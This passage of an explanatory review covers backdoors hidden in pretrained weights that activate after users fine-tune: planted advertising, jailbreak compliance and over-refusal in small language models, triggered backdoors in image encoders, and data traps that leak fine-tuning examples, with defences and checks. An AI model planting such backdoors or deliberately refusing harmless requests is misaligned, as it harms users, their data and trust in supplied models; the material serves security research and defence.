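*N*(*w*) = *B*(*w* + ε)

The supplier minimises a weighted sum of *M*, *R* and *N*.

The gradient of *M* is expensive to calculate exactly, because it depends on how every starting weight affects every weight at the end of the simulated run. For a model with a billion weights, that is a table of 10¹⁸ numbers. FAB uses a first-order approximation, which assumes that a small change in a starting weight carries through the run unchanged:

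gradient of *M* at *w* ≈ gradient of *B* at FT(*w*)

Suppose a model has one weight, the user's loss is (*w* − 5)²/2, and the learning rate is 0.1. One simulated step moves the weight from 2 to 2.3. Raising the starting weight by 0.01 would raise the result by only 0.009, a factor of 0.9. If the gradient of *B* at 2.3 is 4, the exact gradient of *M* is therefore 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while the approximation omits the factor and gives 4. After ten steps the correct factor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the approximation is much too large, although it still has the right sign. With many weights, its direction can also be wrong, so only experiments can show whether the approximation is good enough.

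### Advertising, jailbreaks and refusals

Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours in small language models. The advertising models insert the word "McDonald" into answers to ordinary questions. The jailbreak models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The over-refusal models turn down harmless questions with an excuse. The user then fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets: AlpacaGPT4 (general instructions), CodeAlpaca (programming), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) or PubMedQA (questions about medical research).

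The table gives the share of answers that showed the behaviour, in per cent. The clean models received the same fine-tuning.

| Behaviour and model | Before | AlpacaGPT4 | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, attacked Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Advertising, clean Phi-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak, attacked Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
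| Jailbreak, clean Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Over-refusal, attacked Phi-2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | Not tested |
| Over-refusal, clean Phi-2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 | Not tested |

The clean models are needed to interpret the jailbreak results, because fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safeguards even without an attack. Fine-tuning on mathematics alone raised the clean model's jailbreak rate from 4% to 24%. The attack accounts for roughly the other 70 percentage points.

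Fine-tuning on AlpacaGPT4 hardly activated the advertising or the refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this dataset teaches the model to answer general questions normally, which directly contradicts both behaviours. Fine-tuning on mathematical exercises leaves the model's other answers largely unchanged. Compliance with harmful requests conflicts less with general instructions, and AlpacaGPT4 did activate it, although less effectively than the other datasets.

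The supplier's own simulation also used general instructions, and this may be part of the reason. In further tests that varied the simulated data, the attack always worked worst when the user trained on the dataset that the supplier had simulated. When the user trained on medical data, the advertisement appeared in only 2% of the model's answers if the supplier had simulated training on medical questions, compared with 40% if the supplier had simulated training on general instructions. A supplier who used FAB would therefore gain nothing from knowing the user's data, although such knowledge had helped suppliers in most of the earlier attacks.

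The attack makes the model worse at some ordinary tasks. The advertising version of Phi-2 scored 66.5% on ARC, which consists of school science questions, against 76.3% for the clean model. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, it scored 51.3% against 56.7%. The jailbreak version of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming test and from 68.5% to 56.4% on GSM8K, but gained seven points on ARC. Gloaguen and colleagues call the effect on benchmarks small. A user who expected the official Llama model and knew its scores could notice the 14-point drop in programming, but a user who downloads a model that only one supplier offers has no clean version's scores to compare.

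The supplier can also make the model attractive by improving it in a particular language. In one test, the supplier first trained a Llama model on Galician, which small models handle poorly. The attacked model scored 48% on a Galician test, against 42% for a clean model without that training. After the user fine-tuned the attacked model on medical questions, 92% of its answers contained the advertisement.

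None of the attacked models had more than three billion weights, because every update to the released weights requires simulating another fine-tuning run. Li and colleagues' survey also lists the computing cost and the small size of the tested models as FAB's main limitations. The cost would matter less to an organisation that can afford to pretrain a large model, but these experiments don't show whether the attack would work on one.

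### The user's settings decide how much appears

The supplier doesn't control how the user trains. Gloaguen and colleagues varied the user's settings for the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B, with five runs per setting. The clean model's rate was 0.0% on all three datasets.

| User's fine-tuning | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
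| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate divided by five | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate that rises gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Adafactor, another optimiser | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Plain SGD | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

The behaviour survives long training, but doubling the learning rate almost eliminates it, and a gradual start, which is common practice, cuts it by at least half. These results don't really support the paper's description of the attack as strongly robust. Gloaguen and colleagues argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that an attacker doesn't need every fine-tuning run to work. If thousands of people download a model, a supplier who wants free advertising can be content with reaching only those whose settings suit the attack.

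Other kinds of training that the supplier had not simulated also activated the behaviour. When the user trained the attacked model to copy the output probabilities of a clean one, between 7% and 17% of answers contained the advertisement. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, 12% did. Without the noise term, the rates were usually close to 1%.

The released weights seem to lie in a small harmless region surrounded by misbehaving models. Gloaguen and colleagues added random noise to an attacked model instead of fine-tuning it. A small amount had no effect, but with four times as much, the advertisement appeared in 99% of answers, and in 95% when the supplier had left out the noise term. Plain SGD or a low learning rate may not move the weights out of this region, while a high learning rate may carry them past the misbehaving models. This is an interpretation, and the paper doesn't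 measure how far the weights moved in each run.

It would also explain why LoRA gives some protection against FAB. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, FAB depends on fine-tuning to change the weights, and LoRA's small matrices limit that change.

### Hiding a backdoor in an image encoder

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, attack image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers from which a user's classifier works. Their attack does use a trigger, so somebody must alter the images that the finished classifier receives. Before fine-tuning, the trigger is meant to do nothing. The supplier works in three stages:

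1. It fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder on surrogate images. It then searches for a pattern that makes these copies choose a target class but doesn't have this effect on the original encoder.
2. It trains the encoder to do the surrogate task correctly, and at the same time to choose the target class whenever an image contains the pattern.
3. It trains the encoder to stop responding to the pattern, while keeping the weights and outputs close to those of the original.

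The pattern covers the whole image and changes each colour value by at most 3%, so a person would hardly notice it.

Jin and colleagues think the second stage works because the encoder learns the real task and the backdoor from the same features. The user's fine-tuning would then preserve the backdoor along with the features the task needs. In their experiments, encoders that had learned the real task better in the second stage tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Whether a backdoor survives also depends on its trigger. Backdoors triggered by random noise or a wave pattern also worked at the end of the second stage, but fine-tuning largely erased them.

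They don't know why fine-tuning brings the hidden backdoor back. Their theory covers a narrower question, how far the user's real training can drift from the supplier's simulation. If ρ is the largest difference between the real and simulated gradients, and *S* measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, the gap between the two sets of weights after *T* steps is at most

(1 + η*S*)ᵀ × (gap at the start) + (ρ/*S*) × [(1 + η*S*)ᵀ − 1]

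For η*S* = 0.01, the factor (1 + η*S*)ᵀ is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore useful to the supplier only for short training runs, and the evidence that the attack works comes from experiments, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

Unlike a FAB supplier, this supplier has to guess the user's task. To attack a future pneumonia classifier, for example, it would collect some public chest X-rays. The user's task must also include the target class, and the user's images of that class must look similar to the supplier's.

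In the main test of this requirement, the supplier used RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. The user fine-tuned on a different set of aerial photographs, UC Merced. Jin and colleagues measured the flip rate, which is the share of all images without parking lots that the model labels "parking lot" only when the trigger is added. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the flip rate was 87%, and the classifier was 89% accurate on clean images. The flip rate was lower for two newer encoders, at 49% for CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, and 40% for DINOv2.

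The attack failed when the user's dataset looked less like the supplier's. A supplier who prepared the attack on photographs of house numbers could flip the network's classification of 45% of a user's house-number images. When the user trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST instead, the rate was 0.04%, even though both datasets have the same ten classes.

Training data that contradict the backdoor can also erase it. In one test, the user's data included images that the supplier had poisoned, now with correct labels. The flip rate fell from nearly 100% to 46% when the data included a quarter of the poisoned images, and to zero when they included all of them. The result for a quarter varied enormously between runs. A supplier can largely avoid this by poisoning images that the user is unlikely to have.

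Computing cost was no obstacle for these smaller networks. A complete experiment took between half an hour and six hours on one graphics card.

### Two papers, two views of FAB

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that FAB works under most realistic training choices. Jin and colleagues write that earlier attacks of this type, including FAB, often fail when the user trains the whole model on a different kind of data. The table gives their results after fine-tuning, in per cent. "All images" is the ordinary attack success rate, which also counts images that already belong to the target class.

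| User's data, network and measure | Poison-then-Hide | FAB | Hibernated Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC, ResNet-50, all images | 87.1 | 22.4 | 12.3 |
| UC Merced, ResNet-50, flip rate | 87.5 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Tissue images from another hospital, ResNet-50, flip rate | 71.8 | 58.3 | 63.3 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18, all images | 54.1 | 52.3 | 53.8 |

Poison-then-Hide works far better than the two older attacks on aerial photographs. With CLIP, the older attacks almost never changed the model's prediction for an aerial photograph. The three attacks perform almost equally on house numbers, and on tissue images the differences between them are smaller than the uncertainty.

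The comparison is weak evidence about FAB in its original form. Gloaguen and colleagues designed FAB for text and for behaviours that need no trigger, so Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to images with one. Their version lost the attack's defining property, which is that the weights stay harmless until the user fine-tunes them. Before any fine-tuning, it responded to the trigger 97% of the time on RESISC, whereas the original advertising models showed the behaviour in 0.3% of answers. The original attack also worked best when the surrogate data differed from the user's, although Jin and colleagues write that FAB assumes a strong similarity between pretraining and the user's task.

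FAB can activate a general behaviour in a small language model without knowledge of the user's task, but only for some training settings. Poison-then-Hide can activate a precise error in an image classifier, but the supplier must predict the user's task. It is less sensitive than FAB to how the user trains. In a single LoRA run on house numbers, its success rate was 55%, about the same as with full fine-tuning.

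The near-zero rates before fine-tuning are also stronger evidence of hiding in FAB than in Poison-then-Hide. FAB's released models answer questions competently and don't advertise. Poison-then-Hide's released ResNet-50 classified only 2% of the RESISC images correctly before fine-tuning, no better than guessing among 45 classes, so its failure to label them as parking lots is weak evidence that the third stage has hidden anything.

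### A supplier who knows only ImageNet

*Dormant Backdoor* claims that the attacker doesn't need to predict the user's task. Li, Wang and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, as a stand-in for the user's data. The user then fine-tuned with LoRA on one of five other collections, which covered objects, pets, flowers, food and scenes.

The supplier's loss again has three terms, all close to ideas in FAB. One rewards weights and triggers that produce the attack after simulated fine-tuning, one rewards good performance on clean images after the same simulation, and one keeps the released model's output probabilities close to those of a clean model. The supplier adjusts the trigger and the weights together. It tracks how each starting weight affects the result through the whole simulated run, instead of using FAB's first-order shortcut.

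On all five collections, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. Accuracy on clean images was within two percentage points of the clean model's. The success rate of BadNets, a standard backdoor that works from the start, fell from at least 91% to between 4% and 64% after the same fine-tuning.

These results are more impressive than Poison-then-Hide's, but the conditions were easier. ImageNet and the five collections all consist of ordinary photographs, which resemble one another much more than house numbers resemble handwriting. Training with LoRA is also less likely to undo the supplier's changes. The attack still depends on the target class. Li and colleagues explain that a concept such as "dog" has a similar representation across datasets, which gives the backdoor a stable target. A supplier who knew nothing about the user's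 task couldn't know that it would include dogs. Jin and colleagues did not test Dormant Backdoor on their harder cases.

### Checks before and after fine-tuning

Suppose the billing firm also fine-tunes a chat model to draft replies to patients' letters, and runs standard safety tests on the download before training. An attacked Llama-3.2-3B would pass, since it complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for the official model. The firm would then see its training loss fall as usual even if the model began complying with more harmful requests, because the loss measures only how well the model imitates the firm's example replies.

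The firm would have to repeat the safety tests on the fine-tuned model. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, the planted behaviour appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so the firm could run the tests early and stop. To detect planted advertising, it might only have to read a few dozen replies.

Even if the model fails the tests, the firm may not suspect the supplier, because it could reasonably blame its own fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on programming examples made the clean Llama-3.2-3B comply with 43% of harmful requests, and in a separate test it lowered the clean model's programming score from 57% to 35%.

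Repeating the tests doesn't help much if the behaviour also needs a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues made a version of the advertising model designed to advertise only when a question contains a certain keyword. Before fine-tuning, the keyword had no effect. Afterwards, between 40% and 68% of answers to questions with the keyword contained the advertisement, compared with at most 0.4% of other answers. Image classifiers attacked with Poison-then-Hide or Dormant Backdoor also need both fine-tuning and a trigger to misbehave, so the user can't detect the attack by measuring accuracy on clean test images.

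If the harmful behaviour has no trigger, a user can check for it without fine-tuning. People often store language models at lower numerical precision to save memory, which changes every weight slightly. When Gloaguen and colleagues reduced the weights of an attacked model from 16 bits to 4, the advertisement appeared in 92% of the answers, compared with 0.4% at 8 bits. A user could therefore run safety tests on a 4-bit copy, or on a copy with noise added to the weights, before training. Both checks take little compute and worked very well on the one model and behaviour tested. But a supplier who expected them could try to hide the behaviour in the 4-bit copy too, and the paper doesn't test whether that is possible.

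### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested seven published defences on encoders that they had attacked and the user had then fine-tuned on aerial photographs. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with ResNet-50.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class | Flagged none of five released models and one of five fine-tuned ones, and suspected the wrong classes |
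| DECREE | Searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder treat all images alike | Flagged no model |
| Fine-Pruning | Switches off the channels that are least active on clean images | Success 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62% |
| MIMIC | Trains the model to copy a clean reference encoder | Success below 4% |
| DeDe | Rejects images that a decoder cannot reconstruct well | Rejected 79% of clean images, and success was 96% among those it kept |
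| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it | Success stayed near 100%, and accuracy fell to 62% |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs triggers from unrelated images, then repairs the model | Flagged five of five CLIP models and reduced success to 2%, with 95% accuracy |

The first two defences look for a compact trigger, such as a sticker in one corner. Poison-then-Hide's faint pattern covers the whole picture, which is probably why they miss it.

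Fine-Pruning and MIMIC seem to suppress the backdoor without removing it. After Fine-Pruning, a user would normally train again to recover the lost accuracy. When Jin and colleagues did this, accuracy returned to 92%, but the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 48%. After MIMIC and further training, the success rate was between 7% and 47%, depending on when they applied the defence and which reference encoder they used. The best result required a truly clean reference encoder, which a user with a malicious supplier may not have. After MARTINI and further training, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

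Cleaning the downloaded weights before fine-tuning was no better. When a user applied Fine-Pruning first and then trained normally, the trigger fooled the resulting classifier 60% of the time.

CLIP-Inspector was the clear success, although it works only for CLIP. Jin and colleagues had to adapt it because it was designed for a lighter form of fine-tuning. They report no results for clean CLIP models, so its false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown. They also don't say whether the backdoor returns if the user trains the repaired model further, as it did after the other repairs.

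Other dormant attacks have given similar results. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, whose poisoned models mostly passed six published defences, including Neural Cleanse. Those defences look for abnormal reactions to altered inputs, which a BadBone model doesn't show until the user adapts it. Detection is also unreliable for ordinary backdoors. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) studied more than 30,000 models and found that scanners that need no clean data fail on most pretrained models.

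## Pretrained weights that store the user's training examples

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained weights so that fine-tuning copies individual training examples into them. Unlike a backdoor that changes what the finished model does, this attack lets the supplier read the examples from the weights afterwards.

The user adds a new last layer and trains all the weights with SGD for several passes. In the main version of the attack, the supplier has white-box access to the finished model and compares its weights with the original weights.

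### Reading an input from a unit's weights

Take one ReLU unit with weights *w* and bias *b*, which outputs *w*·*x* + *b* for an input *x* when it is active. Let *r* be the rate at which the loss rises when the unit's output rises. A small increase in one weight raises the output by that increase times the matching input number, and a small increase in the bias raises the output by the same amount. When the unit is active, its gradients are therefore

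gradient for the weights = *r* × *x*

gradient for the bias = *r*

Dividing the first by the second gives *x* exactly, and nobody needs to know *r* to do it.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.9), *r* is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step changes the two weights by −0.08 and −0.36 and the bias by −0.4. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives the input, (0.2, 0.9).

The idea comes from attacks on federated learning, where a server receives the users' gradients and can do the division immediately. A supplier of initial weights sees only the total change over the run. If the unit is later active on a second input, (0.8, 0.1), with *r* equal to 2, the total changes are −0.24, −0.38 and −0.6. The division then gives 0.4 and 0.63, a weighted average of the two inputs. If a unit stayed active through three passes over the billing firm's letters, the division would give an average of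 thousands of them, which would be useless to the supplier.

The supplier therefore needs a unit that is active once and then never again. Feng and Tramèr call such a unit a data trap.

### A unit that works only once

Let *c* be the captured input. The step that records it changes the weights to *w* − η*rc* and the bias to *b* − η*r*. For any later input *x*, the unit's weighted sum is then

(*w*·*x* + *b*) − η*r*(*c*·*x* + 1)

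The first part is what the sum would have been without the capture. The unit stays off if the second part is always at least as large as the first, which requires *c*·*x* + 1 to be positive and *r* to be positive and large. The supplier can ensure that *c*·*x* + 1 is positive by having the unit receive only numbers between 0 and 1, since *c*·*x* is then never negative.

In the example, the second input has *c*·*x* = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the capture lowers its sum by 0.1 × 4 × 1.25 = 0.5. A sum that would have been 0.3 becomes −0.2, and the unit outputs zero. The unit stays inactive from then on, so further training does not change the recorded input.

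The supplier makes *r* large by connecting the trap to the rest of the network through a very large weight, *a*. The sign of *r* depends on the user's new last layer, which starts from random values. If *v*(*i*) is the weight from the trap to class *i*, *p*(*i*) is the network's probability for that class, and *y*(*i*) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

*r* = *a* × sum over all classes of (*p*(*i*) − *y*(*i*)) × *v*(*i*)

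When the trap unit becomes active, its output outweighs everything else the network has calculated, so the network chooses the class with the largest *v*, whatever the input. If that class is wrong, the sum *r* is roughly the largest *v* minus the *v* of the correct class. This is positive, so the training step lowers the unit's output and switches it off. If the class is right, *r* is negative, and the step makes the unit more active.

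With *C* equally common classes, an arbitrary class is right with probability 1/*C*, so the trap switches off with probability about 1 − 1/*C*. This is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000, but only 75% for the billing firm's four queues.

One sentence in the paper gives 1 − 1/*C* as the chance that a trap fails. This must be a slip for the chance of success, because it contradicts the paper's own derivation, and the next sentence multiplies the number of traps by the same figure to get the expected number of captures. With 64 perfectly calibrated traps and ten classes, that is 64 × 0.9, or about 58 captures, whereas the sentence as written would imply about six.

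### How many inputs should activate a trap

Calibration means choosing how easily a trap becomes active. If *D* is the number of training examples, *B* is the batch size and *p* is now the share of examples that would activate a fresh trap, Feng and Tramèr require

*p* > 1/*D* and *p* much smaller than 1/*B*

The lower limit is needed because a trap captures nothing unless an example activates it. If *p* were exactly 1/*D*, one example would activate each trap on average, but by chance about 37% of traps would never be activated. The upper limit is needed because the gradients of all examples in a batch enter the same step, so if two of them activate the trap, it records a mixture before it can switch off. For the billing firm, *p* would have to be more than one letter in 18,000 and much less than one in 32.

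Feng and Tramèr tested 64 traps in a small fully connected network, which they trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 20 passes with a batch size of 64. About ten pictures could activate each trap. When one of the ten comes up, there is about a 6% chance that another is in the same batch, which would lower the expected number of clean captures from 58 to about 54. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. As expected, the failures were either mixtures of two pictures or traps that never switched off.

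The supplier can also influence which training examples a trap captures. When the experimenters set a trap's weights to match a chosen picture, the trap captured pictures that resembled it, often with a very similar background.

A real supplier would have to calibrate the traps on surrogate data, which the experiments did not test directly. Feng and Tramèr calculated the thresholds from the user's own data and simulated a supplier's uncertainty by letting about ten examples activate each trap. The range between 1/*D* and 1/*B* is wide, so a rough guess may well be enough, but surrogate data from a different kind of source could put *p* outside that range.

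### Whole pictures and sentences

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and small square patches in an image. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of blocks. Feng and Tramèr put traps into two transformers, BERT, which processes text, and ViT, which processes images. They had to solve several problems that don't arise in the small network.

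A simple trap captures a single token, so the supplier might recover only one word from each of many sentences. Feng and Tramèr used groups of traps to record whole sentences. Each trap in a group responds to one position in the text, and only if an average over the whole text matches the group's pattern. The traps in a group share one output signal, so they also switch off together.

The model must also stay useful, so the tampered ViT kept eight of its 12 blocks and 448 of its 768 numbers per token for ordinary work. It used the rest to run the traps and carry their signals to the last layer.

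The two parts can't be kept entirely separate. A large gradient from a trap also changes weights that the useful part relies on, and small changes in the weights that prepare the traps' inputs can make later captures fail. Transformers usually have GELU units, which resemble ReLU but don't output exactly zero for negative sums, so a trap made from them never switches off completely and keeps recording faint traces of later inputs.

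A trap that fails to switch off is mostly harmless in the small network, but in a transformer its repeated large gradients can ruin the model. Feng and Tramèr therefore used fewer groups of traps than the task had classes, and reported only runs in which the model stayed usable.

The number of classes therefore matters a great deal. With 50 equally common classes, the chance that 16 groups all switch off is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%. With the billing firm's four queues, it is 0.75¹⁶, or 1%. The supplier could plant just two or three groups instead, but would then get at most two or three letters. It could do better if the firm kept the supplier's last layer, because it could then cause the captured examples to be misclassified. In the small network, no traps failed to switch off when the experimenters did this.

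The user fine-tuned BERT on TREC, a set of 5,452 short questions sorted into 50 types. In one run, the supplier recovered 16 texts. Thirteen contained a complete training question, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", sometimes followed by a few stray words. The stray words appear when a short question doesn't fill all the positions in a group, so the remaining traps capture words from later questions. Two other texts were readable, but so many training questions had activated their traps that nobody could match either text to a single question. The last text was a mix of several questions.

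Sixteen questions are only 0.3% of the training set, but if a firm trained on patient letters, leaking even one complete letter would be a serious breach.

For ViT, the user trained on Caltech 101, which contains pictures of 101 kinds of object. The supplier recovered recognisable greyscale versions of whole pictures at reduced resolution. The loss in accuracy was considerable:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
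|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Reduced ViT without traps | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Reduced ViT with traps | 88.3% | 82.6% |

BERT with traps reached 78% test accuracy on the 50 question types. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a supplier could make up for the lost accuracy by starting from a larger model, but they did not try it.

Some details of these tests favoured the supplier. The user trained the new last layer with a far smaller learning rate than the rest of the network. Many users do the reverse, because the new layer starts from random values and needs the most training. For BERT, the experimenters also replaced the activation function in one of the final layers with ReLU. They say this didn't affect performance, but a supplier who provides only weights can't make that change to the design.

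### Recovering data through queries

A supplier with only black-box access can't subtract the initial weights from the trained ones. Feng and Tramèr showed that such a supplier can still tell whether a particular example was in the training data if it already has a copy of that example.

The supplier sets the weights so that one unit just before the last layer responds strongly to the target example and to nothing else. The last layer's weights for that unit then change only if the target is in the training data. After training, the supplier sends the target to the model and checks whether the outputs have changed substantially. In ordinary training without added noise, this gives perfect membership inference. The attack needs a separate unit for each target, whereas the attacks in the next section make a model leak more about its training data in general.

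Feng and Tramèr also recovered a whole picture through queries, though only from the small fully connected network. The supplier sends inputs in which every number except one is zero, and varies that number until the trap becomes active. Capturing the picture changed the trap's weights by a large multiple of the picture, so the supplier can work out one pixel from the number at which the trap becomes active. If the pixel's value was 0.5, that number is near −2. Recovering every pixel took fewer than 10,000 queries in total.

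The attack uses a pixel value of −2, which no real picture contains, so it works only if the service accepts arbitrary numbers. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would block it, and an attacker could not send such an input to the billing firm as a letter.

### DP-SGD with untrusted initial weights

DP-SGD limits how much any one example can affect the model. At every step, the software calculates a separate gradient for each example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise. This provides a guarantee called differential privacy. For any set of possible results,

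Pr[result with the example] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

where δ is very small, 0.00001 in Feng and Tramèr's experiments. The number ε is the privacy budget. For ε = 1, the factor e^ε is 2.7. For ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, so the guarantee itself promises little. Developers have nevertheless used budgets of this size, because they expected the real leakage to be much lower.

An attacker who sees only the finished model had seemed much less dangerous than the differential privacy bound allows. The proof of that bound covers an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step, and a worst case in which only one example affects some weight. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) found that the bound is nearly exact for an attacker who sees every update.

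Feng and Tramèr's membership attack deliberately creates the worst case, in which almost all of the target's gradient falls on a few weights that no other example affects. Unlike a data trap, the unit must stay active for its target throughout training, so that each appearance of the target adds to the change in those weights.

The test used a small image network that the supplier had pretrained on CIFAR-100. The user kept most of the layers frozen and trained the last one on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. Each image had a 1% chance of being in any batch. The run with ε = 8 took 15,600 steps, so the target appeared about 156 times. If each appearance adds 1 to the mark, the supplier sees a total of about 156 plus noise with a standard deviation of 125 over the whole run, or only the noise if the target was absent.

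The table gives Feng and Tramèr's lower bounds on the leakage. The last column, derived from their formula, shows how often the supplier would be right if the target were equally likely to be present or absent.

| Proven ε | Passes over the data | Leakage, at least | Expected mark | Noise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 17 | 53% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.2 | 27 | 52 | 60% |
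| 5 | 69 | 3.6 | 69 | 83 | 66% |
| 8 | 156 | 5.8 | 156 | 125 | 73% |

The leakage is at least 64% to 73% of the proven ε. Training the last three layers instead of one gave 72% at ε = 3. Feng and Tramèr conclude that loose privacy budgets are unsafe when the user can't trust the model's provider. A user who accepted ε = 8, believing the true leakage was around 1, would be greatly underestimating it.

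The noise still makes a difference, because without it the supplier would be right every time instead of 73% of the time. The leakage of 5.8 describes rare cases of overwhelming evidence, which by the same formula occur for only a few targets in 100,000. For most targets, the supplier gets only weak evidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on the data, but the formal guarantee at ε = 8 would also permit something much worse.

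Feng and Tramèr calculated these bounds instead of attacking many trained models. The calculation assumes that the target's gradient falls entirely on the chosen weights, and in the experiments at least 97% of it did. The frozen layers make this much easier to achieve. The resulting classifiers also had low test accuracies, between 36% and 52%.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested initial weights that increase leakage when the user trains the whole network. Their weights contain no special unit. They pretrained the network on similar data, so that it already handled ordinary examples well and these produced small gradients. An unusual target, in this case a blank picture, then stood out. At a proven ε of 10, they measured the following leakage from the finished model:

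| Task | Random initial weights | Pretrained initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

An honest supplier might well provide weights like these, since users normally want pretraining on similar data. Inspecting the weights for tampering would therefore not protect the user from this kind of leakage.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the cut-off for their guesses using the same results they used to measure success. This is common practice, but they acknowledge that it doesn't give a strictly valid bound. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) rechecked audits of this type, and in one comparison the best valid bound was 12% smaller at ε = 10 and 74% smaller at ε = 1. The correction hardly affects the conclusion about loose privacy budgets, but it leaves little evidence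 about strict ones.

A future proof is unlikely to show that loose privacy budgets are safe in general. In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a case in which hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy. A stronger guarantee against people who see only the finished model would have to assume something about the loss or the initial weights, and a malicious supplier could choose weights that violate the assumption.

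The existing differential privacy guarantee holds for any initial weights, so a user who trains with ε = 1 gets the full protection of ε = 1 even if the supplier is malicious. Shortening the gradients should also interfere with data traps, which rely on one very large step to switch off.

### LoRA, Adam and later versions

Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. Since LoRA keeps the supplied weights fixed, a trap in them can't record training examples. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains that the supplier can't simply move the trap into the small trained matrices, because these usually have no ReLU or GELU after them to separate one example's gradient from another's. The paper's own attack on LoRA requires a server that sees the gradients during training.

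LoRA may protect less well against the membership attack, which worked with frozen layers. Users who build a classifier with LoRA normally train a new last layer too, and training on the target could change that layer's weights through a frozen unit that responds only to the target. Some of the target's gradient would go into the LoRA matrices instead, and the published experiments don't show how much this would weaken the attack.

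Whether the input can be recovered also depends on the optimiser. People usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. The weight changes are then no longer proportional to the input, so dividing them by the bias change doesn't recover it. Feng and Tramèr's data-stealing experiments used plain SGD.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroImprint, a version of the attack that works with Adam. NeuroImprint gives each training example its own memorising unit, which changes at most once during training, so that Adam's running averages can't mix examples. On four language models, it recovered between 59% and 79% of the fine-tuning examples, far more than the 16 questions recovered from BERT.

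The attacker in NeuroImprint has more power than a supplier of weights because it runs a federated learning system and provides an additional trainable component, containing the memorising units, for the model's input layer. The attack still worked when the rest of the model used LoRA. The study therefore shows a risk in accepting extra components along with a model, but it doesn't show that a supplier could achieve the same through the weights of a standard design.

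### What the user could notice

The traps leave visible traces in the weights. Feng and Tramèr's transformers contain large blocks of zeros and some very large values, which ordinary pretrained models do not have. A user who plotted the weights of each layer could probably see that something was wrong, but few users do this, and a more careful supplier might disguise the pattern.

*TriShield* (2026), a defence against NeuroImprint, automates such a check. Before training, it examines the received component for nearly identical rows of weights, rows whose values hardly vary, and biases that are all about equal. These are signs of one particular design. The traps in Feng and Tramèr's small network point in random directions, so a search for nearly identical rows wouldn't find them.

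Unlike a backdoor with a trigger, a data trap is active on the user's own training data, so the training log can reveal it. Each capture makes the network confidently wrong about one example. If the billing firm's model gave the correct queue a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the loss on that letter would be 92, which would raise the average loss of its batch of 32 by almost 3. The size of the gradients would jump in the same step. The user could easily attribute a single jump to an odd letter, but a trap that fails to switch off would cause many jumps and could ruin the model.

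The drop in test accuracy is harder to interpret without a clean model's score, as with the other attacks. The training accuracy might be more informative, because a pretrained network of ViT's size normally fits a few thousand images almost perfectly, and the one with traps reached only 88%.

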